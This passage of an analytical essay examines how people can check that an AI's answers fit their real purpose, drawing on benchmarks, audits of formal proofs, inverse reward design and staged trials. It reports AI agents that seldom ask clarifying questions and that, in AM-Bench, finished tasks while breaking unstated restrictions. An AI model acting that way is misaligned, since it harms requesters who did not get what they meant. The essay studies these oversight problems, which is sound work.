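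A test of unstated requirements can include only those its designers thought of. *Implicit Intelligence* also includes only requirements that the agent could discover from its surroundings. Its pass rates therefore apply to omissions that are easier to catch than considerations nobody has thought of.

### What a model trained on human writing can supply

Many people would reply that the camp example is out of date because the theorem describes a kind of AI that nobody now uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's AI has no information about the requester's wishes except the formula, whereas a language model was trained on a great deal of text about what people need. A language model asked to plan supplies for a relief camp will almost certainly include water. On this view, the model fills most of the gaps in a request by itself.

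Some evidence supports the reply. In the EvalGen study, eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that GPT-4's suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and GPT-4 is far weaker than today's models. Prokop's teams judged that 16% of her 55 incidents, about nine, arose from something nobody could reasonably have known beforehand. Even if all nine were among the 22 that extra code could have averted, at least 13 of the 22 involved something people could have known in time, and a well-read assistant might have mentioned some of these things.

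All five participants who later changed their criteria were among the eight who had liked GPT-4's suggestions. Those suggestions covered what they already knew they wanted, and they discovered the rest by grading answers.

A model can also have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it unless prompted, as Rahman and colleagues found with faulty maths problems. *Position: Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that models absorb outdated and careless habits along with expert ones, and that nobody can check these habits against a source because people never wrote them down as claims. The paper does not measure this, but its argument implies that an AI that relies on usual practice to fill gaps in a request will also repeat some common mistakes.

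Supplying most of the missing considerations may not be enough for a strong optimiser. Suppose the camp now has ten needs that share the 100 loads, and utility is the sum of the logarithms of the loads each need receives. The AI divides the loads equally among the needs it takes into account, except for a hundredth of a load that it leaves for each of the others.

| Needs the AI takes into account | Utility |
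|---|---|
| All ten | 23.0 |
| Nine | 17.1 |
| One | −36.8 |

If headquarters mentions only food and the model thinks of eight more needs, it removes 90% of the loss. By that measure the reply is largely right. But the supply for the tenth need still drops from ten loads to a hundredth of one, and if that need is insulin, meeting the other nine does not make up for that loss to the camp's diabetics. The calculation also depends on the AI pursuing its objective to the limit, which a language model may not do.

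Some considerations have never been written down. The council's planner may know that the village's only doctor doesn't drive, but nobody has recorded it anywhere the AI can look. In other cases, the requester doesn't yet know what they want. GPT-4 could not have learned from any text which of the two participants wanted "Nike" in the results, because the one who wanted it left out realized this only after marking several answers.

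## What a record of correct answers shows

A requester who cannot follow an answer can still look at the system's past performance. If 9,990 of its answers to 10,000 similar requests were correct, accepting the next one seems reasonable. Such a record is reliability evidence, a count of how often past answers met some criterion, used as a reason to accept new ones. Its value depends on who scored the answers, which criterion they used and which tasks the answers came from.

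### Scorers, criteria and tasks

Suppose the company that sold the council its AI has such a record. The company scored the timetables itself by checking whether any other timetable would give a shorter average wait at the stop, and nearly all of them were for towns. The council could conclude that the AI is very good at minimising waits at the stop in towns, but none of the 10,000 checks tested whether people without cars could get to hospital.

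*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using more than 1,850 identity photographs. It was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found a real pattern in the original photographs. But "criminal" in this data meant someone wanted by the police or convicted by a court, and the network's score measured only agreement with that label. Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that no degree of accuracy on the label could justify calling a stranger a criminal. What counts as crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's only input was faces.

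Durán's example of a record from the wrong tasks is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. Durán concludes that a system can be reliable in one place and not in another, though he also notes reports that IBM had exaggerated what Watson could do. Agreement with local doctors is only a criterion for judging the recommendations, so the mismatch doesn't show whether Watson or the doctors were right.

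### Correctness and fit as separate probabilities

Assume that the requester discards every incorrect answer. A request then produces something useful only if the answer is correct and also fits, and the probability of that is

P(fit) = P(correct) × P(fit given correct).

The formula leaves out incorrect answers that would have been good enough, since the requester never uses them.

A record scored for correctness can be used to estimate P(correct). If 9,990 of 10,000 answers are correct, the estimate is 0.999, and the true error rate is very probably between 5 and 18 in 10,000. The record provides no information about P(fit given correct), which could be anything from 0 to 1.

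| P(fit given correct) | P(fit) when P(correct) is 0.999 |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98.9% |
| 0.80 | 79.9% |
| 0.21 | 21.0% |

The last row is plausible, since only 13 of Aletheia's 63 correct answers addressed the problem Erdős had meant. A longer record would make the estimate of P(correct) more precise, but all three rows would still be possible. Making the system more accurate doesn't help much either. If 60% of correct answers fit, raising P(correct) from 99% to 99.9% raises P(fit) only from 59.4% to 59.9%.

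Years of use are evidence that a system's answers serve people well when the people harmed by a bad answer notice it and can complain. A system that often failed them would probably have lost its customers by now. But the Black patients whom the cost-predicting algorithm passed over had no way of knowing that a score had kept them off a list, and researchers had to find the bias.

### Auditing a sample for fit

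The requester can estimate P(fit given correct) by judging a random sample of correct answers for fit. Suppose all 60 answers in the sample pass. If 5% of correct answers failed to fit, the chance of 60 passes in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. The requester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of correct answers fail to fit.

For larger samples the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of answers audited, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, who were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. In the selected series, no patient had lost a limb or died because of an injury to a major blood vessel. By the rule, the true rate of such outcomes could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the largest series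 and 12 in 100 in the smallest.

So 60 judgements of fit are better evidence about fit than 10,000 automatic scores, but they put only a loose bound on the failure rate. One failure among the 60 raises the bound to nearly 8%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 answers without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The bound also applies only to the pool the sample came from. If 9,900 of the 10,000 answers are routine sales reports and 100 are plans for power grids, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of containing no grid plan. Even if all 100 plans were useless, the audit would probably find no errors. A requester who cares most about the plans has to sample them separately.

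The rule assumes that the observations are independent, and answers from one system often aren't. For example, the shop's sales query counted an order once for each parcel. In a month when every order fits in one parcel, the query gives the right total, and 60 of that month's reports would all pass. In December, when people order more, it would be wrong repeatedly. The 60 reports amount to little more than one observation of how the system interpreted "sales". An audit also needs someone who can tell whether an answer fits, which may require understanding what the work is for.

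### Reliability and validity in psychological tests

Psychologists have long had to deal with scores that are consistent but measure the wrong thing. They call a test reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what its designers meant it to measure. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible.

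Data on schoolchildren from 1934 illustrate how a measure may be consistent without measuring the intended trait. Classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy had a reliability of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. But they also correlated at 0.74 with the classmates' ratings of honesty, a supposedly different trait, and at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. That last correlation could never have been high, because the word-association test had a reliability of only 0.28. Still, the classmates were probably reporting, consistently, their general impression of each child.

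When two test suites share a misreading of the task, their agreement shows only that they are consistent, like agreement between two sets of ratings by the same classmates. Comparing test results with what happens when people use the program comes closer to checking validity.

Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) deals with the harder case in which no available criterion is fully adequate. A psychologist who checks an anxiety test against psychiatrists' ratings must then ask whether the ratings are any good, and so on without end. Cronbach and Meehl suggest working out what else should be true if the test measures anxiety, and checking as many of these predictions as possible. In their invented example, scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test could still be measuring academic ambition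 instead. Anxiety becomes a more credible explanation if the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with performance under electric shock, but not with vocational aims.

The council's purpose is like this, because no single figure measures whether people can live in the district without a car. But if the timetable serves that purpose, patients from the village should miss fewer appointments, and its teenagers should stay on at college. Each of these predictions could turn out false, and each is weak evidence by itself.

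Cronbach and Meehl also give some reason for optimism about records of correct answers. People first judged heat by touch, and it was not obvious that a column of mercury measured the same thing. But its readings agreed roughly with touch, varied less between observers and fitted simple physical laws, and people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. An automatic grader that starts by imitating people's judgements of fit could in principle become better than they are in the same way. However, people came to trust the thermometer because of many separate regularities, such as melting points that hardly varied between samples of a material, and a high rate of agreement with touch would not have been enough.

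### The case for relying on records

Rejecting every result that nobody can follow would be unreasonable. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) makes the philosophical case for accepting some of them, starting from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to people who don't know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified, and essentially opaque if human limits mean they could never know them all. Most scientific computing is essentially opaque, so if scientists had to survey every step before believing a result, they would have to give up computer simulation.

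Durán and Formanek's alternative builds on process reliabilism, a theory of justification that they take from Alvin Goldman. On this theory, people are justified in a belief if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if they can't explain the process. Goldman compares it to an espresso machine. After a good cup from a reliable machine, the next will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck. Computational reliabilism applies the idea to computers, so that researchers are justified in believing the results of a reliable simulation. Goldman's version doesn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want reasons for that as well. They name four sources:

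- Verification and validation compare the program with its mathematical model, and its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis compares models that work in different ways. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which tracked individuals, agreed closely on when it would peak but differed by 5 to 10% on how many people it would infect.
- A history of successes and failures shows which techniques have worked before.
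- Experts decide what to assume and what range of results is plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source by itself.

They warn that a technique with a good record in one domain may fail in a very different one. In his later work, Durán adds that reliability depends on more than a track record. The algorithm must also be built on sound knowledge of its subject, and other researchers must have tested and debated it. By a "true" output he means one that is adequate for its purpose, so a correct answer that doesn't fit the purpose would count as a failure. He can therefore dismiss the face classifier despite its 95% score. Computational reliabilism gives people grounds for using a system without inspecting its workings, but not for assuming that its correct answers fit their purpose.

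Critics want more than a record of correct answers. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* replies to an objection from Humphreys, who argues that some errors are so egregious that they should end our reliance on an algorithm, however rare they are. For example, two systems that each get 10 answers in 10,000 wrong have the same error rate, even if one misspells street names and the other leaves oxygen out of hospital transfers. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that rigorous science needs information about the nature and source of a model's errors, which researchers can use to filter its outputs. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) offers a more modest version of reliabilism. It claims only that a reliable process gives people defeasible reasons to act on its outputs, meaning reasons that further evidence can overturn.

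Medicine offers a practical argument for relying on results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for decades without a settled explanation. Doctors have also made mistakes by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this would stop it returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. If doctors rejected a diagnostic system with a tested record in favour of a less accurate one whose reasoning they could follow, some patients would be harmed.

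This is a good argument about outcome evidence, which measures results on the thing that matters. The trials that overturned the surgeons' theory produced this kind of evidence because they followed what happened to patients. A drug can also have an excellent record on a laboratory measurement, and records of that kind have badly misled doctors.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some people have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. These beats are a risk factor for death, so in the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the beats would prevent sudden deaths. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports the results for two of the three drugs.

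The researchers first tested whether a drug could suppress each patient's extra beats, and included only those who responded. By the criterion doctors were using, the treatment had already worked for everyone in the comparison. The researchers then randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo and followed them for ten months on average.

| | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
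|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs died at 2.4 times the rate of those on placebo, which is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The researchers stopped using both drugs after the excess appeared in an interim review in 1989.

Other measurements would not have revealed the harm. Fainting, new heart attacks, angina and the need for a pacemaker or bypass surgery were about equally common in both groups. An individual doctor would probably have missed the harm too, because some deaths are expected after a heart attack and the patients' heart traces would have looked better. Among 20 such patients, a doctor could expect 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them.

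By counting deaths, the researchers in the trial discovered that the drugs had been judged by the wrong quantity. To do this, they needed to know what the treatment was for, but not how it worked. When Echt and colleagues published the results, they still didn't know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

### When outcomes can serve as evidence

The arrhythmia trial had several advantages, and many delegated tasks lack at least one of them. Deaths are hard to overlook, and these came within months. Nearly 1,500 people took part, and the placebo group showed how many would have died anyway. Everyone involved agreed that survival was what mattered.

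Some outcomes are hard to see. Neither the council's ticket counts nor a passenger survey would include the villagers who had moved away, so the council would have to look for people who no longer use the service.

Outcomes must also recur often enough to show a pattern, and detecting a change in a rare harm takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a system had doubled a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 23,500 cases with the system and as many without it. A company that answers millions of customers could run such a comparison, but a government that wants one plan for its power grid can't. Plans for smaller grids or other countries may differ from that plan in the respect that matters.

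Evidence of slow harms arrives too late to help people judge an AI while it is in use. If an AI designs a dam that weakens over 30 years, the evidence about that design will take 30 years to appear. By then the developer will have replaced the AI many times, so the record will describe a system that nobody uses. The record may still help people choose what to check in new designs.

It must also be possible to tell what caused an outcome, and a record of deaths isn't always enough for that. Researchers once trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it ranked those with asthma as lower risk. The ranking was accurate because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have removed the treatment that made the scores accurate. The researchers preferred a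 less accurate model that they could read and correct. One could reply that the network correctly predicted who dies under present care, and so was fit for finding patients whom present care fails. Even so, its record came from hospitals that weren't yet acting on its scores. To learn what acting on them would do, someone would have to try it on some patients and compare them with others.

The table gives a rough judgement of how some delegated tasks compare.

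| Task | How often it recurs | When a bad result shows | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery routes | Many times a day | The same evening | Depots that keep the old routes |
| Software repairs | Daily | Days, or years for a security flaw | The previous version |
| Drug for a common disease | Thousands of patients | Months to years | A placebo group |
| District bus timetable | Once a year | A year or more | A similar district |
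| National power grid plan | Once in decades | Years to decades | None that is close |
| A kind of work never done before | Never yet | Unknown | None |

A requester can sometimes move a task up the table by gathering evidence about outcomes. For example, the council could try the new timetable on weekdays for three months, keep the old one in a neighbouring valley for comparison, and telephone people who had stopped travelling. But a new kind of work, which is often what people will want from a superhuman system, has no past outcomes.

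Knowing many outcomes is of little use until someone says which of them matter. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Two councillors could disagree in the same way about a year in which the buses carried 5% more passengers and the village lost its service. One would conclude that the AI's timetable had worked, and the other that it had failed.

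## Ways to check fit without following the whole answer

The requester often has to accept or reject an answer before there is any evidence of how well it worked, but some checks can be done by then. The AI can ask questions before it starts, and another system can compare a short part of the finished answer, such as its formal statement, with what the requester wrote. These checks still require some effort from a person, but much less than following the whole answer would.

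### Asking before starting

The council's AI could have asked whether every village had to keep a bus. A councillor could have answered in one word without knowing anything about timetabling.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much such questions help. They took tasks with complete instructions, deleted one or two pieces of information from each, and ran AI agents with and without a tool for questioning the user. A language model with the full instructions played the user and answered only questions about the deleted parts. The table gives results for four of the five models on 100 tasks that involve choosing and using software tools. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in three attempts.

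| Model | Full instructions | Details deleted, no questions | Details deleted, questions allowed | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The two scores are 100% because the researchers kept only tasks that those models could already do. Asking recovered 43% to 67% of the lost successes. Whether a model asked also depended on the kind of work. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of attempts on these tasks but in only 11% on code repairs, where Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could hurt agents' performance more than deleting it, because they often guessed with confidence.

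In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether models notice missing information and whether they make use of the answers when they ask. They shortened the descriptions of 500 software problems to leave out important details. When the instructions required models to ask questions, success rates rose by up to 74% compared with working without asking, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it achieved with full descriptions. When the instructions said only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the shortened problems. Telling it that questions were critical to success cut this to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the instructions.

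Those models are old now, but newer ones also tend not to ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user. On information-finding tasks, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% concerned something the user had omitted, and 53% concerned something the user had already stated.

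Gaps in instructions may be most dangerous when the result doesn't reveal them. *AM-Bench* ran 48 tasks in complete and incomplete versions, with 20 combinations of model and agent software. When the goal was missing, agents completed only 13.8% of tasks, so a requester would have seen that something had gone wrong. When restrictions on the agents' actions were missing, they completed 77.5%, about as many as with full instructions, and every completed run broke a restriction. The agents could learn about an unstated restriction only by asking, and they rarely asked. Nobody answered their questions in this experiment, but *AM-Bench* estimates that full answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, and from zero to only 3.2% when the restrictions were missing.

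Developers can train agents to ask more clarifying questions. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions together, it correctly judged whether to ask in about 84% of cases. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that a useful question must be relevant to the task's success and answerable by the user, and that further questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result.

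The simulated users in the first two experiments had the full instructions, which real requesters do not. Requesters whose criteria are still changing may give answers they would revise after seeing a result. An AI also can't ask about a consideration that hasn't occurred to it. For this check to work, requesters have to understand their purpose well enough to answer the AI's questions, but they don't have to understand the work.

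### Translating a formal statement back into words

When an answer comes with a formal statement, a requester who can't read the formal language can have another system put it into plain words. In blind back-translation, that system doesn't see the original request. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, do this in two steps:

1. One model receives the formal statement and whatever definitions it needs to read it. It describes in plain English what the statement guarantees.
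2. A second model receives this description and the requester's own wording. It decides whether they mean the same, and names any difference.

The first model isn't shown the request, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is more likely to read sorting into the contract. In one example, the request was to remove the front element of a list. The formal contract instead required the result to keep every element from the first to the second-last, which removes the last one. The first model wrote that the result contains "all elements except the last one", and the second reported the mismatch.

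A judge can also check for logical implication instead of general similarity. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) instructs the judge to check whether the back-translation implies the original and whether the original implies the back-translation. Suppose the original request is for a sorted list with the same items as the input, but the back-translation requires only that the output be in increasing order. The original implies the back-translation, but not the other way round, so the formal statement fails.

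Amster and colleagues tested back-translation on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement, in four formal languages. They or earlier researchers made the faulty pairs by damaging good ones. About a third of the pairs were rewritten without a change of meaning, so a judge couldn't score well just by noticing edits. The score averages the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected. Back-translation scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, depending on the language. A single model that saw both texts scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, or up to 88.9% when it also had the back-translation judge's list of harmless rewrites. When the first model could see the requirement, the share of faulty statements caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, which supports hiding the requirement from that model.

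However, back-translation's advantage nearly vanished with the strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which already scored above 91% when shown both texts directly, though that comparison used a slightly weaker version of the method. Most of the gain came from accepting more good statements. In Lean, back-translation rejected 88.4% of the faulty statements, while the single model with the list rejected 95.9%. A requester who mainly fears accepting a wrong statement would have done better there with the direct question. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, on Lean statements written by models and labelled by people, in which back-translation did clearly worse than direct judging.

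Suppose that 100 of 1,000 Lean statements are faulty. At the rates above, back-translation rejects 88 of them and also about 113 of the 900 good ones. It accepts about 800 statements, of which 12 are faulty, so the share of faulty statements falls from 10% to 1.5%. But more than half of the about 200 rejected statements are good, and someone has to identify them.

As the AI that writes the statements improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the rejections. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) used two AI judges from different model families. For two of the systems they tested, a further AI review found that only 4 of the judges' 54 rejections were real translation errors.

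Back-translation compares the statement with the request, so it can't find a fault in the request. The website's version of Erdős problem 75 would have passed this check, because a faithful formal version of it lacks the same condition. The requester still has to know what the technical terms in the plain description mean, and may also have to read some formal language. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026), which formalizes economics papers, puts each paper's definitions and theorem statements in one short file. A person needs to check only that file, although the proofs can run to more than 100,000 lines. Garg thinks this step is limited by the number of contributors who know Lean well enough.

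### AI audits of statements written by experts

Checking is worthwhile even when experts wrote the statements. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, wrote out the main results of 50 papers in Lean by hand. The team, which includes Kevin Buzzard, spent ten months on the work and reviewed every statement in depth. They then had AI models audit each file three times, using Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again.

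| Result of the audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| No issue of mathematical significance | 32 |
| Mistake in the team's formal statement | 11 |
| Missing assumption in the published paper | 7 |

The audits found mistakes in 22% of statements that experts had written and reviewed. With only 50 papers, the true rate for work of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%. Another collection, FormalConjectures, contained 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026 and had accepted 511 fixes for statements that did not match their intended meaning. That is about one fix for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed more than one.

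Most of the seven missing assumptions were trivial to a specialist, but without them the theorem was false. One theorem bounds a probability by a multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ measures the size of certain sets. The paper had left out the condition that ℓ be at least 2. If ℓ is 1, then log ℓ is 0, and the bound fails because the probability is positive.

The AI auditors received the paper and the Lean file and were asked to look for subtle differences, test special cases, and try to prove or disprove the formal statement by some easy route. An easy proof of a hard theorem suggests that the formal statement is wrong. People on the team then reviewed everything the auditors reported and made the corrections. They haven't found any more errors since releasing the dataset. By October, other groups had submitted accepted formal proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. Because mathematicians had already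 proved these theorems on paper, each formal proof is further evidence that its statement matches the original theorem.

Sometimes neither a person nor an AI could tell from a paper what it meant. For example, a "solution" of a differential equation can be a classical one or one of several weaker kinds, and papers don't always specify which. In such cases, Browning and colleagues asked the paper's authors.

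In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) describe a system that gives an auditor more evidence. It tests each new definition by trying to prove well-known facts about it, as Dirichlet's theorem tested the library's definition of the zeta function. It also deletes comments from AI-written code before judging it, so that a comment describing what the code should do can't mislead the judge. They don't report how often the judge alone was right, though human experts confirmed the statements formalized from all seven papers.

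### Critics that look for what is missing

To find an omission, a critic needs a list of what should be there. LeanTrail, the tool Venturim, Silva and colleagues present in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), makes this list from every definition, lemma and theorem in the source paper. For each item, an ordinary program selects up to 20 pieces of Lean code that might correspond to it, and a language model decides whether any of them has the same meaning. Another ordinary program then checks that the proof is complete.

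In tests on 98 items from three projects, LeanTrail distinguished entirely missing items from the rest in at least 97 cases in every run. Deciding how well an item was covered was harder, and about 92% of those judgements agreed with two human annotators. For one partly covered theorem, the paper required a single constant that works for every set, while the code allowed a different constant for each set, which is a weaker claim.

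Another kind of critic looks for gaps in the specification. Amster and colleagues describe AlphaVerus, which tries to satisfy a specification with a trivial program. If it succeeds, the specification is missing something, as Lahiri's was when an empty list satisfied it. They also cite a benchmark in which a model asked for its opinion missed a quarter of the faults that running code exposed.

Critics also do better when they examine one small step at a time. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits each written proof into small steps, translates the suspicious ones into Lean, and discounts any translation that drops or changes an assumption. On 350 olympiad problems, the system correctly located the first error, or confirmed that there was none, in 81.4% of cases, compared with 72.3% when the same underlying model judged the proofs directly.

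All of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where the critic has a paper, a proof or a specification to work from. The hospital that wanted to move 30 patients had only a purpose, so a critic would have had to think of oxygen unprompted. The best agent in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test of unstated requirements passed fewer than half the scenarios. Critics built on similar models would probably miss a good deal, although a critic has an easier job than an agent that must also do the work. Critics can also raise so many small complaints that the decisive faults get lost, as happened in Kirgis and colleagues' study. The requester doesn't have to find the omissions, but does have to understand their consequences well enough to distinguish serious ones, such as a missing oxygen supply, from trivial ones, such as a missing page number.

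### Misreadings that the author and auditor share

An auditor catches a misreading only if it reads the request differently from the answer's author. Suppose the author misreads 10% of requests, and each auditor misses 20% of the misreadings it doesn't share. The table compares auditors that share none of the author's misreadings with auditors that share half of them.

| Number of auditors | Misread requests left, none shared | Misread requests left, half shared |
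|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 5.04% |

In the last column, no number of auditors can bring the figure below 5%.

Running the same model again adds little. When Venturim and colleagues ran each of their judges three times, 96 or 97 of the 98 verdicts were identical, so most of the errors were systematic. A different model helps more. Of the items that Gemini 3.8 Flash reported as fully covered, 17.9% were not. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only about half of the items that were fully covered. A person could concentrate on the cases where the two disagree.

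The Annals audits had a further advantage because people wrote the statements and AI models checked them, and people and models probably make different mistakes. If one AI writes an answer and another audits it, both may have learned the same usual reading of "remove duplicates" from similar text. Someone who knows what the result is for can settle which reading is right, as can a test on a case where the readings give different results.

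### Inferring the aim from the request

An AI can also treat the request as a clue to the purpose instead of as the purpose itself. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors proposed a method for this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They worked with robots that follow a reward, a formula that scores outcomes. A designer writes the formula with certain situations in mind, and it may be wrong elsewhere. The robot therefore asks which true aims would have led a sensible designer to write this formula for those situations. In slightly simplified notation,

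P(w | r, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β V(r, w, M)) / Z(w)

Here w is a possible true aim, r is the formula the designer wrote, and M is the set of situations the designer had in mind. V(r, w, M) is how well things turn out, judged by w, when the robot follows r in M. β measures how carefully the designer chooses, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every formula the designer could have written. The fraction is the probability that a designer with aim w would write r.

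Suppose the council could have asked for either the shortest average wait or the lowest fuel use, and imagined only timetables that serve every village. A timetable made for short waits is worth 10 points to a council that wants short waits and 6 to one that wants low fuel use. A timetable made for low fuel use is worth 6 to the first council and 10 to the second. With β = 0.5, the probability that a council picks the request matching its aim is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³), or about 88%. The council asks for the shortest wait.

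| Possible aim | Probability before | Chance of this request | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short waits only | 60% | 88% | 73% |
| Short waits, and a bus for every village | 20% | 88% | 24% |
| Low fuel use | 20% | 12% | 3% |

The request almost rules out the third aim but can't separate the first two, because both lead to the same judgment of every timetable the council had imagined. The AI then finds that removing the village's buses would shorten the average wait. This gains 0.1 points if the council wants only short waits, but loses 100 points if it wants every village to have a bus. Since there is a 24% chance that the council wants every village to have a bus, the AI should keep a village bus or ask.

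The original paper uses a similar case. A designer writes a reward for ground that contains grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava, which the reward doesn't mention. In small simulated worlds, robots that used the method and planned for the worst case among the designer's plausible aims crossed lava less often than robots that took the reward literally.

The calculation works only if the right aim is on the list, so somebody had to give the AI the idea that a council might care whether every village has a bus. The AI also has to know which situations the requester had in mind and assume the requester chose the wording fairly sensibly. A robot that plans for the worst possible meaning of everything unfamiliar may do nothing.

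In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann and co-authors extended the method by having the system ask the designer to choose between candidate rewards, selecting the questions it expected to be most informative. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also treats the stated reward as an approximation to an unknown true reward. It assumes that the stated reward carries no information about the real environment beyond what the true reward already carries, so the AI can't learn about surprises there from the designer's wording. With either approach, the requester doesn't need to follow the AI's plan but does have to recognise their own aim among the options.

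### Trial use in small steps

A requester can also try an answer on a small scale, watch what happens, and undo the change if necessary. Unlike the other checks, a trial can expose a problem nobody had thought of, if someone notices the effect.

Companies that run websites routinely do this by showing a change to a random fraction of users. Kohavi and co-authors reported in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009) that only about a third of the changes tested in well-run experiments at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. The people who proposed the changes knew the product well and expected them to work.

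Suppose a company has 10,000 customers and tries an AI's new billing rules on 500 of them. If the rules go badly wrong for one customer in 100, the trial has an over 99% chance of including at least one failure, and it harms about 5 customers instead of the 100 that a full launch would. If the rules go wrong for one customer in 1,000, the trial has a 39% chance of including a failure, and a second stage with 2,500 other customers has a 92% chance. Expanding in stages catches rarer failures while limiting the harm, as long as the company can undo each stage and the affected customers complain.

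A small trial can't reveal effects that appear only at full scale. For example, 500 lorries might jam a side road even if a trial with five didn't. A trial can also end before a slow harm appears. If villagers waited a year before moving away, a three-month bus trial would end too soon to show this.

The company also has to measure the right thing. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi et al., 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. To see that these increases didn't mean the bug had improved Bing, the team had to understand why people use a search engine, but they didn't need to know how its ranking worked.

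## Whether judging fit requires understanding

As with the Bing experiment, a judge of fit may need to understand only some things. A judge might understand the purpose, the request, the answer's consequences, or the answer's inner workings (both how it works and how the AI arrived at it). Understanding any of these means knowing how things depend on one another well enough to say how changing one would affect another. For each kind of understanding, the table gives a question about the bus timetable that such understanding would let a councillor answer.

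| What the councillor understands | A question they could answer |
|---|---|
| The purpose | If every villager owned a car, would the village still need a bus? |
| The request | If it said "all time lost" instead of "waiting time", would another timetable win? |
| The consequences | If the buses stopped, how would the village's patients get to hospital? |
| The inner workings | If passengers stopped arriving at random, would the proof still hold? |

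### Understanding as a grasp of dependencies

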